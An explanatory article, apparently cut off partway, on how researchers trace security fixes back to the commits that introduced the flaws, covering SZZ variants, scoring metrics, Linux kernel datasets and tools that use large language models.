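# Using large language models to find the commits that introduced vulnerabilities

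## What a vulnerability-introducing commit is and why defenders look for it

A vulnerability-introducing commit is the recorded change to a program's code that created a security flaw. Developers often discover a flaw years after it was written. When they repair it, they know which lines fixed the flaw but usually not which earlier change introduced it. They need to find that change to determine which released versions are at risk. Since 2005, researchers have built tools that search for it automatically. The oldest method, SZZ, traces the lines that a repair deletes back through the project's history. Many newer tools use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and code.

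### How a project's history records a flaw

Most software projects keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores the project as a series of commits. Each commit is one change to the code, with its author, its date, a written description (the commit message) and a diff, which lists the lines added and deleted. An edited line appears in the diff as one deletion and one addition. Maintainers periodically publish the current state of the code as a numbered release, and most users install these releases. The command git blame shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

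Take an invented photo viewer with this history:

| Date | What the commit does | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Adds a line that copies a photo's title from the file into a space for 64 characters, without checking the title's length | Begins |
| June 2019 | Renames the variable that holds the title | Present |
| August 2021 | Changes the indentation of the file | Present |
| January 2023 | Adds an option to the copying line for other alphabets | Present |
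| May 2024 | Replaces the copying line with one that stops at 64 characters | Gone |

Before the fix commit of May 2024, a title of more than 64 characters spilled over into neighbouring memory, and an attacker could have used a specially made photo to crash the program or do worse. Suppose the project published release 1 in January 2019, release 2 in 2020, release 3 in 2022 and release 4 in June 2024. Releases 2 and 3 are vulnerable, because the March 2019 commit introduced the flaw. But git blame, run on the copying line just before the fix, gives the January 2023 commit, which last changed that line. Anyone who took that commit for the origin would conclude that no release had ever contained the flaw. The commit messages may not help either. The March 2019 commit probably had a message like "Show photo titles", since its author did not know that anything was wrong.

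Real histories can look much the same. *TraceVIC* (Tanish, Okhravi and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of one line of the Linux kernel behind CVE-2014-2309 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a known vulnerability). The flaw let a remote attacker exhaust a machine's memory by making it store routing entries without limit. Two early commits edited the line harmlessly. A later one created the flaw by adding a setting that exempted new entries from the kernel's count of them. Two more harmless edits followed before the fix, so the commit that introduced the vulnerability was neither the oldest nor the newest edit of the line.

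### Who needs the answer, and how long flaws last

Many organisations maintain their own copies of open-source projects, and for each fix they have to decide whether their copy contains the flaw. Delays at this stage leave N-day vulnerabilities, flaws that are public but that some systems have not yet patched (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *LLMBisect*). Users need to know whether the version they run is exposed. Many check the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, but its lists of affected versions contain errors. Researchers want introducing commits for their datasets. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing collections typically label only the code just before the fix as vulnerable, and so leave out every earlier version that already had the flaw.

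Vulnerabilities usually stay in the code for years, so many earlier versions are affected. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) linked 5,914 CVEs in eleven open-source projects to their fix commits and measured the time from the first contributing commit to the last fix. The average was about 1,501 days, or four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The projects differ widely. Chromium, the code base behind Google's browser, averaged 758 days, and the network tool tcpdump averaged 3,169. The Linux kernel averaged 1,732 days, which Tanish and colleagues mistakenly cite as the study's general average.

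Most of these lifetimes are estimates. Alexopoulos and colleagues had reliable records of the introducing commits for 1,171 CVEs. For the others, they ran git blame on and around the lines that the fix changed, then averaged the dates of the commits it returned, giving more weight to those that came up more often. When they tested this method on the CVEs with reliable records, the estimated lifetimes were on average only 117 days too long, but the errors on single flaws had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. These errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of flaws, but they matter to a distributor who has to know whether a particular release contains a particular flaw.

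More recent figures are of the same order. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifespans for vulnerabilities in published software packages ranging from 847 days in Crates, Rust's package collection, to 1,473 days in RubyGems, Ruby's.

### Tracing back from a fix, and judging a new commit

Researchers use almost the same vocabulary for two different tasks. One is backward tracing, which starts after someone has found and fixed the flaw. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) define the task as taking a fix commit and finding the earlier commits whose changes caused or contributed to the bug. Often there is only one. They write about bugs of every kind, but the task is the same for security flaws. The fix is a strong clue because its diff usually points to code near the problem and its message may explain what went wrong.

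In commit-time detection, a tool must decide without any such clue whether a newly submitted change introduces a vulnerability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents*, treat this as a judgment from the diff, the commit message and the surrounding code. Nobody yet knows whether the change contains a flaw, let alone what kind, and most commits in ordinary development contain none. For the photo viewer, a tool would have had to flag the March 2019 commit on the day it was submitted. A good score on backward tracing is therefore not evidence that a tool will score well on commit-time detection.

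The tasks are connected, though, because backward tracing supplies the labeled examples for commit-time detection. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents (language models that use tools over several steps) on real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. Public advisories typically identify the fix but not the introducing commit, so they first had to trace each flaw back. They then checked the trace by running an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the program: the code before the suspected commit, the code with it, and the code with both the commit and the later repair. Only the second version could fail. Of their 265 cases, 217 passed mechanical checks, mostly this one, and people decided the other 48. (Seven of the 265 are failed repairs of an existing flaw rather than introducing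 commits.) Without such a check, a wrong trace becomes a wrong label in benchmark or training data.

### Which commit counts as the introducing one

Researchers have no agreed definition of a vulnerability-introducing commit. Qi and colleagues choose the earliest commit in which the vulnerability appears. Their annotators identified the root cause of each flaw, then checked each commit in the history to see whether the flaw was already present. Zhang and colleagues accept that several commits may contribute to a bug. They choose the last of these, which makes the bug triggerable, because they think the vulnerability exists only from that point. Tanish and colleagues choose the commit whose change creates the vulnerable condition. They exclude later commits that only expose the flaw and earlier commits that only add code that later becomes involved in it.

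In the photo viewer, all three definitions lead to March 2019. Suppose instead that the copying line at first handled only titles that the program itself had written, which never exceeded 40 characters, and that a commit in February 2020 began to pass it titles from downloaded files. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the introducing commit is now the one from February 2020, because nobody could trigger the overflow before then. Under Tanish and colleagues' definition, it is still the one from March 2019, which created the unchecked copy. Qi and colleagues' rule gives March 2019 only if the annotator counts an unchecked copy as a vulnerability even when no outsider can reach it. If release 2 came out in January 2020, its users are not in danger, so February 2020 is the more useful answer for them, but a company that took the copying code into its own product needs to know about March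 2019.

The "earliest commit" and "last contributing commit" rules also give different answers when a flaw is removed and later reintroduced. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2017-18174, that entered the code in 2015. About a year later, a developer removed it while tidying up the code, without marking the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a commit that added new features brought the flaw back, and the final fix came within a month. The first rule picks the 2015 commit, while the second picks the one that reintroduced the flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues date the flaw from 2015 because people who run stable versions and install only critical patches would probably never have received the unmarked removal.

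*An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) reviews earlier work that distinguishes the first commit at which a program fails from the commit that introduced the bug. On that view, a change did not necessarily introduce a bug just because the program worked before it and failed after it. This conflicts with the definition of Zhang and colleagues. It is also an objection to the three-version check that Yang and colleagues used. In the altered photo viewer, for example, a test with a long-titled downloaded photo would accept February 2020 and reject March 2019. Some bugs have no introducing commit. A program may work until the system it runs on upgrades a library that the program depends on, in which case no change in the project's own history caused the bug.

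Studies differ on how many commits introduce a vulnerability. Qi and colleagues assign exactly one introducing commit to each fix in their hand-labelled data. Tanish and colleagues tested their tool on 79 flaws with 135 valid introducing commits in total, and *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports an average of at least four contributing commits per vulnerability. These counts depend partly on what people count as one vulnerability. CVE-2019-10207, for example, covers missing checks in the Bluetooth drivers of several manufacturers, and its fix commit lists five introducing commits spread over eight years. The counts also differ because "contributing" is a looser term than "introducing", so a tool may score poorly on one dataset only because its results fit another dataset's definition.

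### How researchers score the tools

Most papers report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a tool's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the tool found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a flaw has one introducing commit, and a tool returns four commits, including the correct one. Its recall is 1 because it found the only introducing commit. Its precision is 1/4, or 0.25. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25, or 0.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by returning half the commit history. Tanish and colleagues also report F2, which gives more weight to recall, because they think missing the true commit is worse than giving an analyst a few extra commits to inspect. The F2 for the same four commits is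 0.625.

Papers also differ in how they combine results over many fixes. Risse and Böhme compute precision and recall for each fix and then average them. Qi and colleagues divide the total number of correct commits by the total number returned. If the example included another fix, for which the tool returned a single, correct commit, averaging over the two fixes would give a precision of 0.625 and an F1 of 0.77. Pooling the commits would give two correct out of five, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. Recall would be 1 either way. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers combine results in the same way.

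If a tool gives exactly one answer per fix and each fix has exactly one right answer, precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, the share of fixes the tool gets right. For example, if the tool is right on 40 of 50 fixes, then 40 of the 50 commits it returned are correct and it found 40 of the 50 commits there were to find, so all three scores are 0.8. Zhang and colleagues report their results as accuracy. The equality no longer holds if the tool sometimes declines to answer or if a flaw has several introducing commits. A tool that correctly returns one of two introducing commits has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5.

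In commit-time detection the same measures apply to warnings. If 10 of 1,000 new commits introduce a vulnerability, and a tool flags 50 commits and catches 8 of those 10, its recall is 0.8 but its precision is only 0.16. Developers would have to look into 42 false alarms to find the 8 real flaws. On a test set in which half the commits introduced a vulnerability, a tool with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on harmless commits would have a precision of about 0.95.

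## Tracing deleted lines through history, 2005 to 2023

Researchers first automated the search for commits that introduced bugs to study bugs in bulk. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) wanted to know which kinds of change tend to cause bugs, and needed to find thousands of such changes without reading each one. They ran their method, later named SZZ after their initials, on the histories of Eclipse, a programming tool, and Mozilla, the code behind the Firefox browser. In both projects, changes made on a Friday were the most likely to need a later fix.

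### How SZZ works

The method takes a project's history and its database of bug reports, and has four steps:

1. Find the fix commits by looking for bug-report numbers in commit messages. Some numbers mean something else, as in "Updated copyrights to 2004", so the method scores each match. It checks, for example, whether the report's status is "fixed" and whether the commit's author was responsible for that bug.
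2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of these lines, run the equivalent of git blame on the version just before the fix. This gives the last commit that changed the line.
4. Remove commits dated after the bug report, since they cannot have caused a bug that someone had already seen. A late commit stays in only if it was itself an attempted fix, or if there is separate evidence that it caused some other bug.

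The original SZZ paper gives the example of a fix that changes lines 20 and 40 of a file and deletes line 60. A user had reported the bug on 3 April 2003. The last commits to touch the three lines date from 12 February, 23 May and 10 June of that year. Only the February commit, which introduced a division by zero on line 20, can be responsible, because the other two came after the report. Later papers mostly start from a known fix commit and often use "SZZ" to mean little more than steps 2 and 3.

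Śliwerski and colleagues define a bug-introducing change as one that a fix later undoes. Their algorithm, SZZ, therefore assumes that the lines a fix deletes or edits caused the bug, and that the last commit to change those lines before the fix introduced it. They did not measure how often this is true, but they recognized one difficulty and ended the paper by asking which change to choose when several commits have altered the same line.

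### Ignoring edits that cannot cause a bug

*Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) showed how harmless edits mislead SZZ. In the first version of its example, a programmer writes a condition that tests for the opposite of what it should. In the second, another programmer renames the function and moves a bracket from the end of the faulty line to its own line. In the third, someone corrects the condition and, in the same commit, rewords a comment and deletes a blank line. SZZ traces the comment and the blank line as if they could contain the bug. It traces the condition only to the second version, where the bracket moved, and so misses the first version, where the bug was introduced.

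Their improved method, now known as AG-SZZ, ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting. It also builds an annotation graph, which links each line to the line or lines it came from in the previous version, so it can follow code that is moved or whose function is renamed. In Eclipse and the email program Columba, the automatic steps removed 36 to 48% of SZZ's false answers and 14% of its omissions. But Kim and colleagues had no independent record of which commits introduced the bugs, so they counted any difference between SZZ's output and that of their own full procedure as an error. That procedure included a manual check that the changes in each fix were real repairs.

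*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes variants that ignore more kinds of edits. MA-SZZ skips meta-changes, which leave the source code unchanged: copying code to a new branch (a parallel line of development), merging one branch into another, or changing a file's properties. RA-SZZ also skips refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function. The programs it uses to recognise refactoring work only on Java. Two more variants, R-SZZ and L-SZZ, select one commit per fix from those that the deleted lines lead to. R-SZZ selects the newest, and L-SZZ selects the one that changed the most lines.

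All these methods fail on the photo viewer described earlier. The last commit to change its copying line, in January 2023, added an option for other alphabets. Because that commit changed what the program does, the methods return it instead of the March 2019 commit that created the flaw.

### The newest commit or the oldest

To find the commit that introduced a vulnerability, *V-SZZ* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) selects the oldest commit in a deleted line's history. This choice relied on an earlier finding that more than half of vulnerabilities had been present since the first version of the program. V-SZZ runs git blame on the deleted line, looks for a matching line in the version before the commit it finds, and repeats both steps until there is no earlier match. Lines of C and C++ match if their text is at least 75% similar, while Java lines are matched by comparing the grammatical structure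 of the code.

One of their examples is CVE-2015-1830, a flaw in the message server Apache ActiveMQ that let attackers place files in any folder on Windows. The fix replaces a line that cleans up file names. If the last commit to change that line had introduced the flaw, no released version would have been vulnerable. The commit that first added the line is two commits further back. Counting from that commit, all 5.x versions before 5.11.2 are vulnerable, which matches the CVE record.

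The two rules are easy to write down. For one deleted line, let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the commits that changed it before the fix, from the newest to the oldest. Tanish and colleagues express the chosen commit, c*, as:

SZZ: c* = c₁

V-SZZ: c* = cₙ

AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ and RA-SZZ take the newest commit that is not of a kind they ignore. If only one commit ever changed the line, SZZ and V-SZZ agree. If there are three or more, the right one may be in the middle, and then both are wrong. This is what happens with CVE-2014-2309, the Linux kernel flaw that let a remote attacker fill a machine's memory with routing entries. The line in question calls the function that creates an entry:

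| Position | Commit | What it did to the line |
|---|---|---|
| c₅ | f2fc6a5 | Added an argument to the call |
| c₄ | 5c1e6aa | Added a second, empty argument |
| c₃ | 957c665 | Added the setting DST_NOCOUNT, which exempts new entries from the kernel's count |
| c₂ | 97bab73 | Shortened the first argument |
| c₁ | 8b96d22 | Added an argument for the routing table |
| Fix | c88507f | Removed the exemption for entries with a particular flag |

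The correct answer is c₃. SZZ's rule gives c₁, so it would mark the vulnerable releases between c₃ and c₁ as unaffected. V-SZZ's rule gives c₅, so it would mark some releases that never had the flaw as vulnerable. Always choosing the middle commit would be no better in general, because a commit's position does not indicate what it did.

Bao and colleagues tested V-SZZ on 172 vulnerabilities whose introducing commits they had labelled by hand. On the C and C++ projects, its F1 was 0.736, against 0.617 for SZZ, the best of the older methods. On the Java projects the lead was small, 0.630 against 0.608 for AG-SZZ. The 172 vulnerabilities had 188 fix commits, of which 92 changed code with more than one earlier commit. In all but four of these 92 cases, an older commit had introduced the vulnerability.

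This strongly supports the oldest-commit rule, but the test was biased towards it. When the lines of a fix led to different introducing commits, the annotators took the earliest as the true one, much as V-SZZ does. They also left out fixes that deleted more than five lines, where irrelevant lines are more of a problem. One of the four exceptions was CVE-2018-14884, in PHP. The last commit to change the faulty line introduced the bug by replacing a fixed number with a computed length that left out a colon. Several older commits had only changed the indentation. SZZ correctly picks the last commit, while V-SZZ goes back too far.

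### When the flaw is not in a deleted line

Sometimes the introducing commit never changed the lines that the fix deletes. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel flaw in which the fix deletes a line that clears a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. The line was harmless at first, but a later commit added a call below it that uses the pointer, and from then on the kernel could crash. V-SZZ returns the commit that added the deleted line. The commit that added the call is not in that line's history, so no rule for choosing among c₁ to cₙ could find it.

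Fixes also delete lines that have little to do with the bug. Neural-SZZ (2023) tries to filter these out before tracing. As Risse and Böhme summarise it, Neural-SZZ ranks the deleted lines by their relevance to the bug using a graph neural network, a model that learns from items and the links between them. SZZ then traces only the top-ranked lines. LLM4SZZ later used a language model for a similar task. A good ranking reduces false answers, but it cannot help if none of the deleted lines leads to the right commit. Qi and colleagues give an example from the kernel's file-sharing server, where the fix adds a condition to an existing check, so Git records the old check as a deleted line. The flaw is in a later statement that uses the unchecked value, and the fix does not change that statement.

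An addition-only fix gives these methods nothing to trace at all. Suppose the photo viewer's developers had left the copying line as it was and inserted a new line above it that rejects titles of more than 64 characters. The diff would contain no deleted line, and SZZ would return no answer. Such fixes are common for security flaws, where the mistake is often a missing check:

| Source of the count | Fixes | Addition-only | Share |
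|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, C and C++ projects | 4,037 | 1,030 | 25.5% |
| Tanish and colleagues | 755 | 183 | 24.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, recent NVD entries | 557 | 87 | 15.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Linux kernel | 200 | 28 | 14.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, the text editor Vim | 125 | 17 | 13.6% |
| Bao and colleagues, Java projects | 1,282 | 172 | 13.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, tcpdump | 101 | 1 | 1.0% |

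Bao and colleagues' test excluded fixes that only add lines. They argued that such flaws usually date from the first version of a file, so one could blame the commit that created the file. Zhang and colleagues ran V-SZZ with this fallback on their 28 addition-only fixes, and it was wrong on all 28. Another variant, A-SZZ, traces all the lines in the block of code containing the addition. Tanish and colleagues' tool starts from a few existing lines around the addition.

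### What the Linux kernel's records show

Most earlier tests of SZZ variants used a few hundred bugs or fewer, with labels made by the researchers themselves. The Linux kernel's history contains a much larger set of labels. Since October 2013, kernel developers have routinely included a line in fix commits that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the identifier and title of the commit being repaired. Other developers review this tag along with the rest of the change. Fewer than 200 fixes had the tag in 2013, and from 2019 on, 11,000 to 13,000 had it each year.

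Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 fix commits with such tags, up to November 2022. Most of them fix ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. In a random sample of 383, about 81% of the tags clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. The annotators, who were not kernel experts, could not tell for another 7%. Some of the rest pointed to a commit that had only added the feature in which the bug later appeared, or to an earlier, incomplete fix. Zhang and colleagues checked the tags of 200 kernel vulnerabilities and corrected 11.

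With so many labelled fixes, Lyu and colleagues could work out where the introducing commit was each time the original SZZ failed:

| Result for SZZ | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found every introducing commit | 43,846 | 57.7% |
| Found some but not all | 1,002 | 1.3% |
| Failed: the fix deletes no lines | 13,285 | 17.5% |
| Failed: the introducing commit only deleted lines | 361 | 0.5% |
| Failed: further back in a deleted line's history | 3,115 | 4.1% |
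| Failed: elsewhere in the same function's history | 4,994 | 6.6% |
| Failed: elsewhere in the same file's history | 3,965 | 5.2% |
| Failed: in the history of other files | 5,478 | 7.2% |

Even a rule that always chose the right commit from the histories of the deleted lines would find an introducing commit for only about 63% of these fixes; the rest require searching elsewhere. Among the 3,115 fixes whose introducing commit was further back in the same line's history than SZZ's answer, Lyu and colleagues found 1,272 introducing commits one step before that answer, 1,489 at the oldest commit and 354 somewhere in between. Always choosing the oldest commit would therefore correct some of SZZ's failures, but it would also give the wrong answer in some of the much larger number of cases where the newest commit was right.

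The scores are what one would expect from this. Lyu and colleagues measured the F1 scores in the first column below on the whole collection. Risse and Böhme measured those in the other two columns, using a sample of 200 fixes from the same collection and another of 100 fixes from September 2025 to January 2026.

| Method | All 76,046 fixes | Sample of 200 | 100 newer fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
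| AG-SZZ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| RA-SZZ | not tested | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| L-SZZ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| R-SZZ | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| V-SZZ | not tested | 0.49 | 0.47 |

On the sample of 200, no variant did better than the original SZZ, and in the other columns none beat it by more than 0.02. R-SZZ leads on the full collection because 96% of the fixes there have exactly one introducing commit. SZZ returns 1.76 commits per fix on average when it returns any, so its precision is 0.42, against 0.59 for R-SZZ. It makes up for most of this difference with higher recall (0.58 against 0.45).

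On C code, RA-SZZ gets the same scores as MA-SZZ, as expected, because it cannot recognise refactoring in C. But it did no better on Java, where it scored 0.42 and 0.29 on Risse and Böhme's two test sets, well below the original SZZ's 0.57 and 0.48. The clearest gain for a variant was on fixes from other C and C++ projects, where R-SZZ scored 0.59 and SZZ 0.53.

V-SZZ's results depend a good deal on the labels. It beat SZZ on the three sets that Qi and colleagues labelled by hand, with F1 scores of 0.35 against 0.26 for recent NVD entries, 0.40 against 0.29 for tcpdump and 0.67 against 0.48 for Vim. On their Linux set, whose labels come from `Fixes:` tags, it scored slightly lower than SZZ (0.41 against 0.43). The hand labels identify the earliest commit in which the flaw was present, which suits V-SZZ because it looks for the oldest commit.

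Zhang and colleagues, who treat the last contributing commit as the one that introduced a vulnerability, found that V-SZZ identified the correct commit for 102 of 200 kernel vulnerabilities. In 45 of the 98 errors, the correct commit had changed an existing line that the fix later deleted. The disagreement over whether vulnerabilities are "old" is therefore partly about which commit counts as introducing them.

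### Running a trigger and matching functions

Two other families of methods don't use the history of individual lines. One needs an input that triggers the flaw and runs it on older versions to see where the failure begins. This avoids guessing which lines matter, but Zhang and colleagues point out that small differences between versions often stop the input from working even where the flaw is present.

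SymBisect avoids this problem with symbolic execution, which analyzes code using symbols in place of actual values to check whether some input could cause the failure. It uses a recording of the known trigger to choose which paths to explore. It still needs that trigger, which does not exist for most kernel CVEs, and it handles only out-of-bounds memory access and use of memory that the program has already released. The analysis also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that it found the right commit for 24 of the 32 bugs in its own test set. In five of the eight failures, it allowed variables to take values that were impossible in the real program. In the other three, the recording did not lead it to the vulnerable path.

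The other family matches code. V0Finder takes the functions that a fix changes, as they were just before the fix, and compares them with the same functions in every older version. If the functions are identical after it removes superficial differences, it counts the older version as vulnerable and treats the commit that made them identical as the introducing commit. This requires the source code of the older versions and a fix that changes at least one function, but no trigger or deleted line. However, any substantive edit to the function breaks the match, even one unrelated to the flaw. In the photo viewer, V0Finder could trace the flaw back only to January 2023, although the unchecked copy was already there in 2019. It was right on 66 of Zhang and colleagues' 200 vulnerabilities, and 84 of its 134 errors came from edits unrelated to the flaw.

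The choice between tracing and matching matters less when the aim is a list of affected releases, because a wrong commit can still fall between the same two releases as the right one. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) compares 12 tracing and matching tools on 1,128 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. According to the study's website, *How effective are current tools in identifying affected versions of vulnerabilities?*, the tracing tools did better on average, though several matching tools had similar F1 scores and often higher precision. The best tool got the complete list of affected versions right for fewer than half of the vulnerabilities.

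## Language models added to the tracing pipeline, 2024 to 2025

SZZ and its variants work from code alone, ignoring the fix commit's message even when it names the faulty function. They choose among candidate commits by date or size because they do not analyze what each commit did. Language models can process text and code together, so researchers began adding them to these methods in 2024. They hoped a model could use the message to work out what had gone wrong and reason about why a line is dangerous, even if the fix does not change that line.

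In *LLM4SZZ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example from the Linux kernel. A loop printed a line about each device in a list, but another part of the kernel could change the list while the loop ran. The fix takes a lock before the loop. Its diff deletes three lines: a variable declaration, the start of the loop and the print command. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explained the bug correctly and excluded the declaration. The other two lines led to two earlier commits. The model ruled out one because it had only changed an argument of the print command, and chose the other, which had added the loop.

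The same model made mistakes on a larger fix, which changed four files in the database Accumulo. According to the commit message, the program had failed to check that an instance name existed. When given the whole commit, the model identified a line in a test file as the cause. When given only the right file, it still chose a wrong line, because the diff did not show the statement that sets the name. It found that statement when it was given the complete function. But long extracts also cause mistakes, so the designers of these tools had to choose how much code to give a model and which decisions to leave to it.

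### Choosing the lines to trace

Vercation, which Cheng, Shar and colleagues (2024) presented in *LLM-Enhanced Static Analysis for Precise Identification of Vulnerable OSS Versions*, uses the model only to choose lines:

1. A conventional program-analysis tool starts from the lines and variables that the fix changes, and collects the statements that affect them or depend on them.
2. GPT-4 receives these statements, the CVE description and two worked examples, and picks the statements that make up the flaw.
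3. Vercation uses git blame to go back through the commits that changed those statements. At each one, it checks whether the statements already existed in some form before the commit. It compares the structure of the code as well as its text, so a loop rewritten in another style does not count as new.
4. It stops at the first commit before which too few of the statements existed, and returns that commit.

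One example is CVE-2017-14169, in the video software FFmpeg. The fix deletes only one line, an incomplete check on a number read from the file. The dangerous statements come later, where the program reserves memory for that many items and reads them in. V-SZZ traces the check, while Vercation can trace the later statements too.

Step 4 uses a weighted score:

score = (2a′ + b′) / (2a + b)

Here a is the number of chosen statements that call functions often involved in flaws of that type, such as memory copying, and b is the number of other chosen statements. a′ and b′ are the numbers in each group that already existed before the commit. If the score is below 0.7, Vercation takes the commit as the origin. Suppose GPT-4 chose two copying statements and three others, and three of these five already existed. If one of the three is a copying statement, the score is 4/7, or 0.57, and the search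 ends. If two are, the score is 5/7, or 0.71, and the search continues.

On 74 vulnerabilities in 11 C and C++ projects, Vercation's lists of affected versions had an F1 of 0.924, compared with 0.832 for V-SZZ. Without the model, Vercation traced everything that the analysis tool collected, and its F1 was 0.489. Adding GPT-4 raised it to 0.757, the worked examples to 0.899, and an instruction to reason before answering to 0.924. These scores are for versions, not commits, and they are probably a little high, since Cheng and colleagues tuned the 0.7 threshold and two others on the same 74 vulnerabilities. However, in the journal version, *VERCATION*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar F1 of 0.931 on a larger set of 122 vulnerabilities.

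Some of Vercation's errors come from small edits that create a flaw but barely change the structure of the code. For example, the commit that introduced CVE-2014-2309 added one setting to an existing function call.

*LLM-SZZ*, which Fan, Liu and colleagues presented in September 2025, also uses text to choose the line. Its model combines the code with the CVE description to find the line at the root of the vulnerability. People write such descriptions after they understand the flaw, so the text may contain information that the diff lacks. Fan and colleagues report a gain of more than 16% in precision over earlier methods on projects in several programming languages.

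### Asking about one commit at a time

*COMMITSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2025) uses the model to check candidate commits instead. The tool lists the earlier commits to the file that the fix changes. For each one, it shows the fix and the earlier diff to DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and asks whether that commit caused the vulnerability, yes or no. The prompt includes SZZ's assumption as advice, saying that a commit which added the lines the fix deleted is probably the cause. If the model never answers yes, the tool returns the most recent commit.

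On 284 cases from the V-SZZ dataset, CommitShield had an F1 of 0.78, against 0.63 for V-SZZ. The gain was mostly in precision (0.74 against 0.52), with recall only slightly higher (0.82 against 0.79). CommitShield's main weakness was that the model accepted too many commits. The search stops within ten commits of one the model wrongly accepts, so it can end before it reaches an older commit that introduced the vulnerability. In one case the model wrongly accepted nine commits before it reached the right one.

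A case that Wu and colleagues count as a success suggests why. The flaw made a network connection close too early, and the fix cleared a flag that the program should have ignored. The model accepted an earlier commit that handled the same flag, on the grounds that it lacked the safeguard that the fix later added. But no commit before the fix included that safeguard, so the same argument would apply to any earlier commit to that code.

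### Testing the model on the fix first

Language models can analyze some bugs correctly but not others, and LLM4SZZ (April 2025) tries to determine which before it relies on the model's output. The fix commit provides a test with a known answer, because the code just before it contains the bug and the code just after it does not.

GPT-4o-mini first summarises the cause of the bug and discards irrelevant files. It then reads the complete functions that the fix changes and writes a hint, which lists the statements that cause the bug and those that repair it, with reasons. Finally, it gets a short extract from each of the two versions and has to say whether the bug is present. What happens next depends on its answers:

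- If it judges both versions correctly, LLM4SZZ runs git blame on the faulty statements in the hint, which may include lines that the fix did not change. It goes through the resulting commits from newest to oldest, and the model judges the code just before and just after each one. The tool returns the first commit that turned correct code into faulty code.
- If it gets either version wrong, or if no candidate passes, the model only ranks the faulty statements by their relevance to the cause. LLM4SZZ traces the highest-ranked ones and returns the most recent commit they lead to.

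About 64% of the Linux fixes and about 60% of the fixes in other projects went through the first strategy. Tang and colleagues looked at 50 of the cases in which the model did not understand the bug. In 32 of them, even the shortened extract was 330 to 1,887 lines long. In the other 18, the fix was too subtle for the model. Some fixes, for instance, only changed the order of statements, so the same statements appeared in both versions.

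The tests covered 2,102 fixes for bugs of all kinds:

| Test set | Best earlier method | Its F1 | F1 of LLM4SZZ | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | SZZ and R-SZZ | 0.507 | 0.588 | 16.0% |
| GitHub projects in C | R-SZZ | 0.620 | 0.663 | 6.9% |
| GitHub projects in Java | Neural-SZZ | 0.520 | 0.587 | 12.9% |
| Apache projects in Java | Neural-SZZ | 0.442 | 0.482 | 9.0% |

The gains are between 4 and 8 points in absolute terms. They do not seem to come from GPT-4o-mini having memorized the answers, since LLM4SZZ scored 0.609 on 500 Linux fixes dated after the model's training data ended. LLM4SZZ also found 158 introducing commits that none of the older methods had found, 115 of them for addition-only fixes.

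The model helped little without the surrounding procedure. When it only explained the bug and chose the lines to trace, the F1 on Linux was 0.531, barely above SZZ. Using a single strategy for every fix gave 0.566 with ranking and 0.538 with before-and-after. Without the hint, the before-and-after strategy scored 0.487, below SZZ.

Like SZZ, LLM4SZZ can return only commits reached by tracing the lines it selects. In Tang and colleagues' examples, it traces each line back one step. For the photo viewer's copying line, that step leads only to the January 2023 commit. The model might well detect that the flaw predates that commit, but it would have no older candidate to select, so the tool would return the same wrong commit. In 27 of 50 sampled failures, tracing every line of the functions shown to the model would still have missed the introducing commit. The model selected the wrong lines in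 11 of the others and the wrong candidate in 12.

### How LLMBisect collects and compares candidates

Zhang and colleagues presented LLMBisect at NDSS, a security conference, in 2026. It searches more widely for candidate commits than the earlier tools and has the model compare them with one another. Their main example is a flaw in n_gsm, a Linux driver that lets several connections share one line to a modem. When the kernel shuts it down, a cleanup function stops the timers and releases the memory. A change in the modem's status could make the driver queue more data and restart a timer after the cleanup had begun. The kernel then crashed because it needed resources that were already gone. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations happen.

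The fix adds a check to `gsm_modem_update()`, which now rejects status changes on a dead connection. The introducing commit added the timer in other functions and did not change `gsm_modem_update()`, so V-SZZ and V0Finder cannot find that commit. But the fix's message describes the problem and names the cleanup function, `gsm_cleanup_mux()`, which the introducing commit did change.

LLMBisect makes three separate lists of candidates:

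- **Function history.** This list contains every earlier commit that changed a function the fix also changes. It is usually long.
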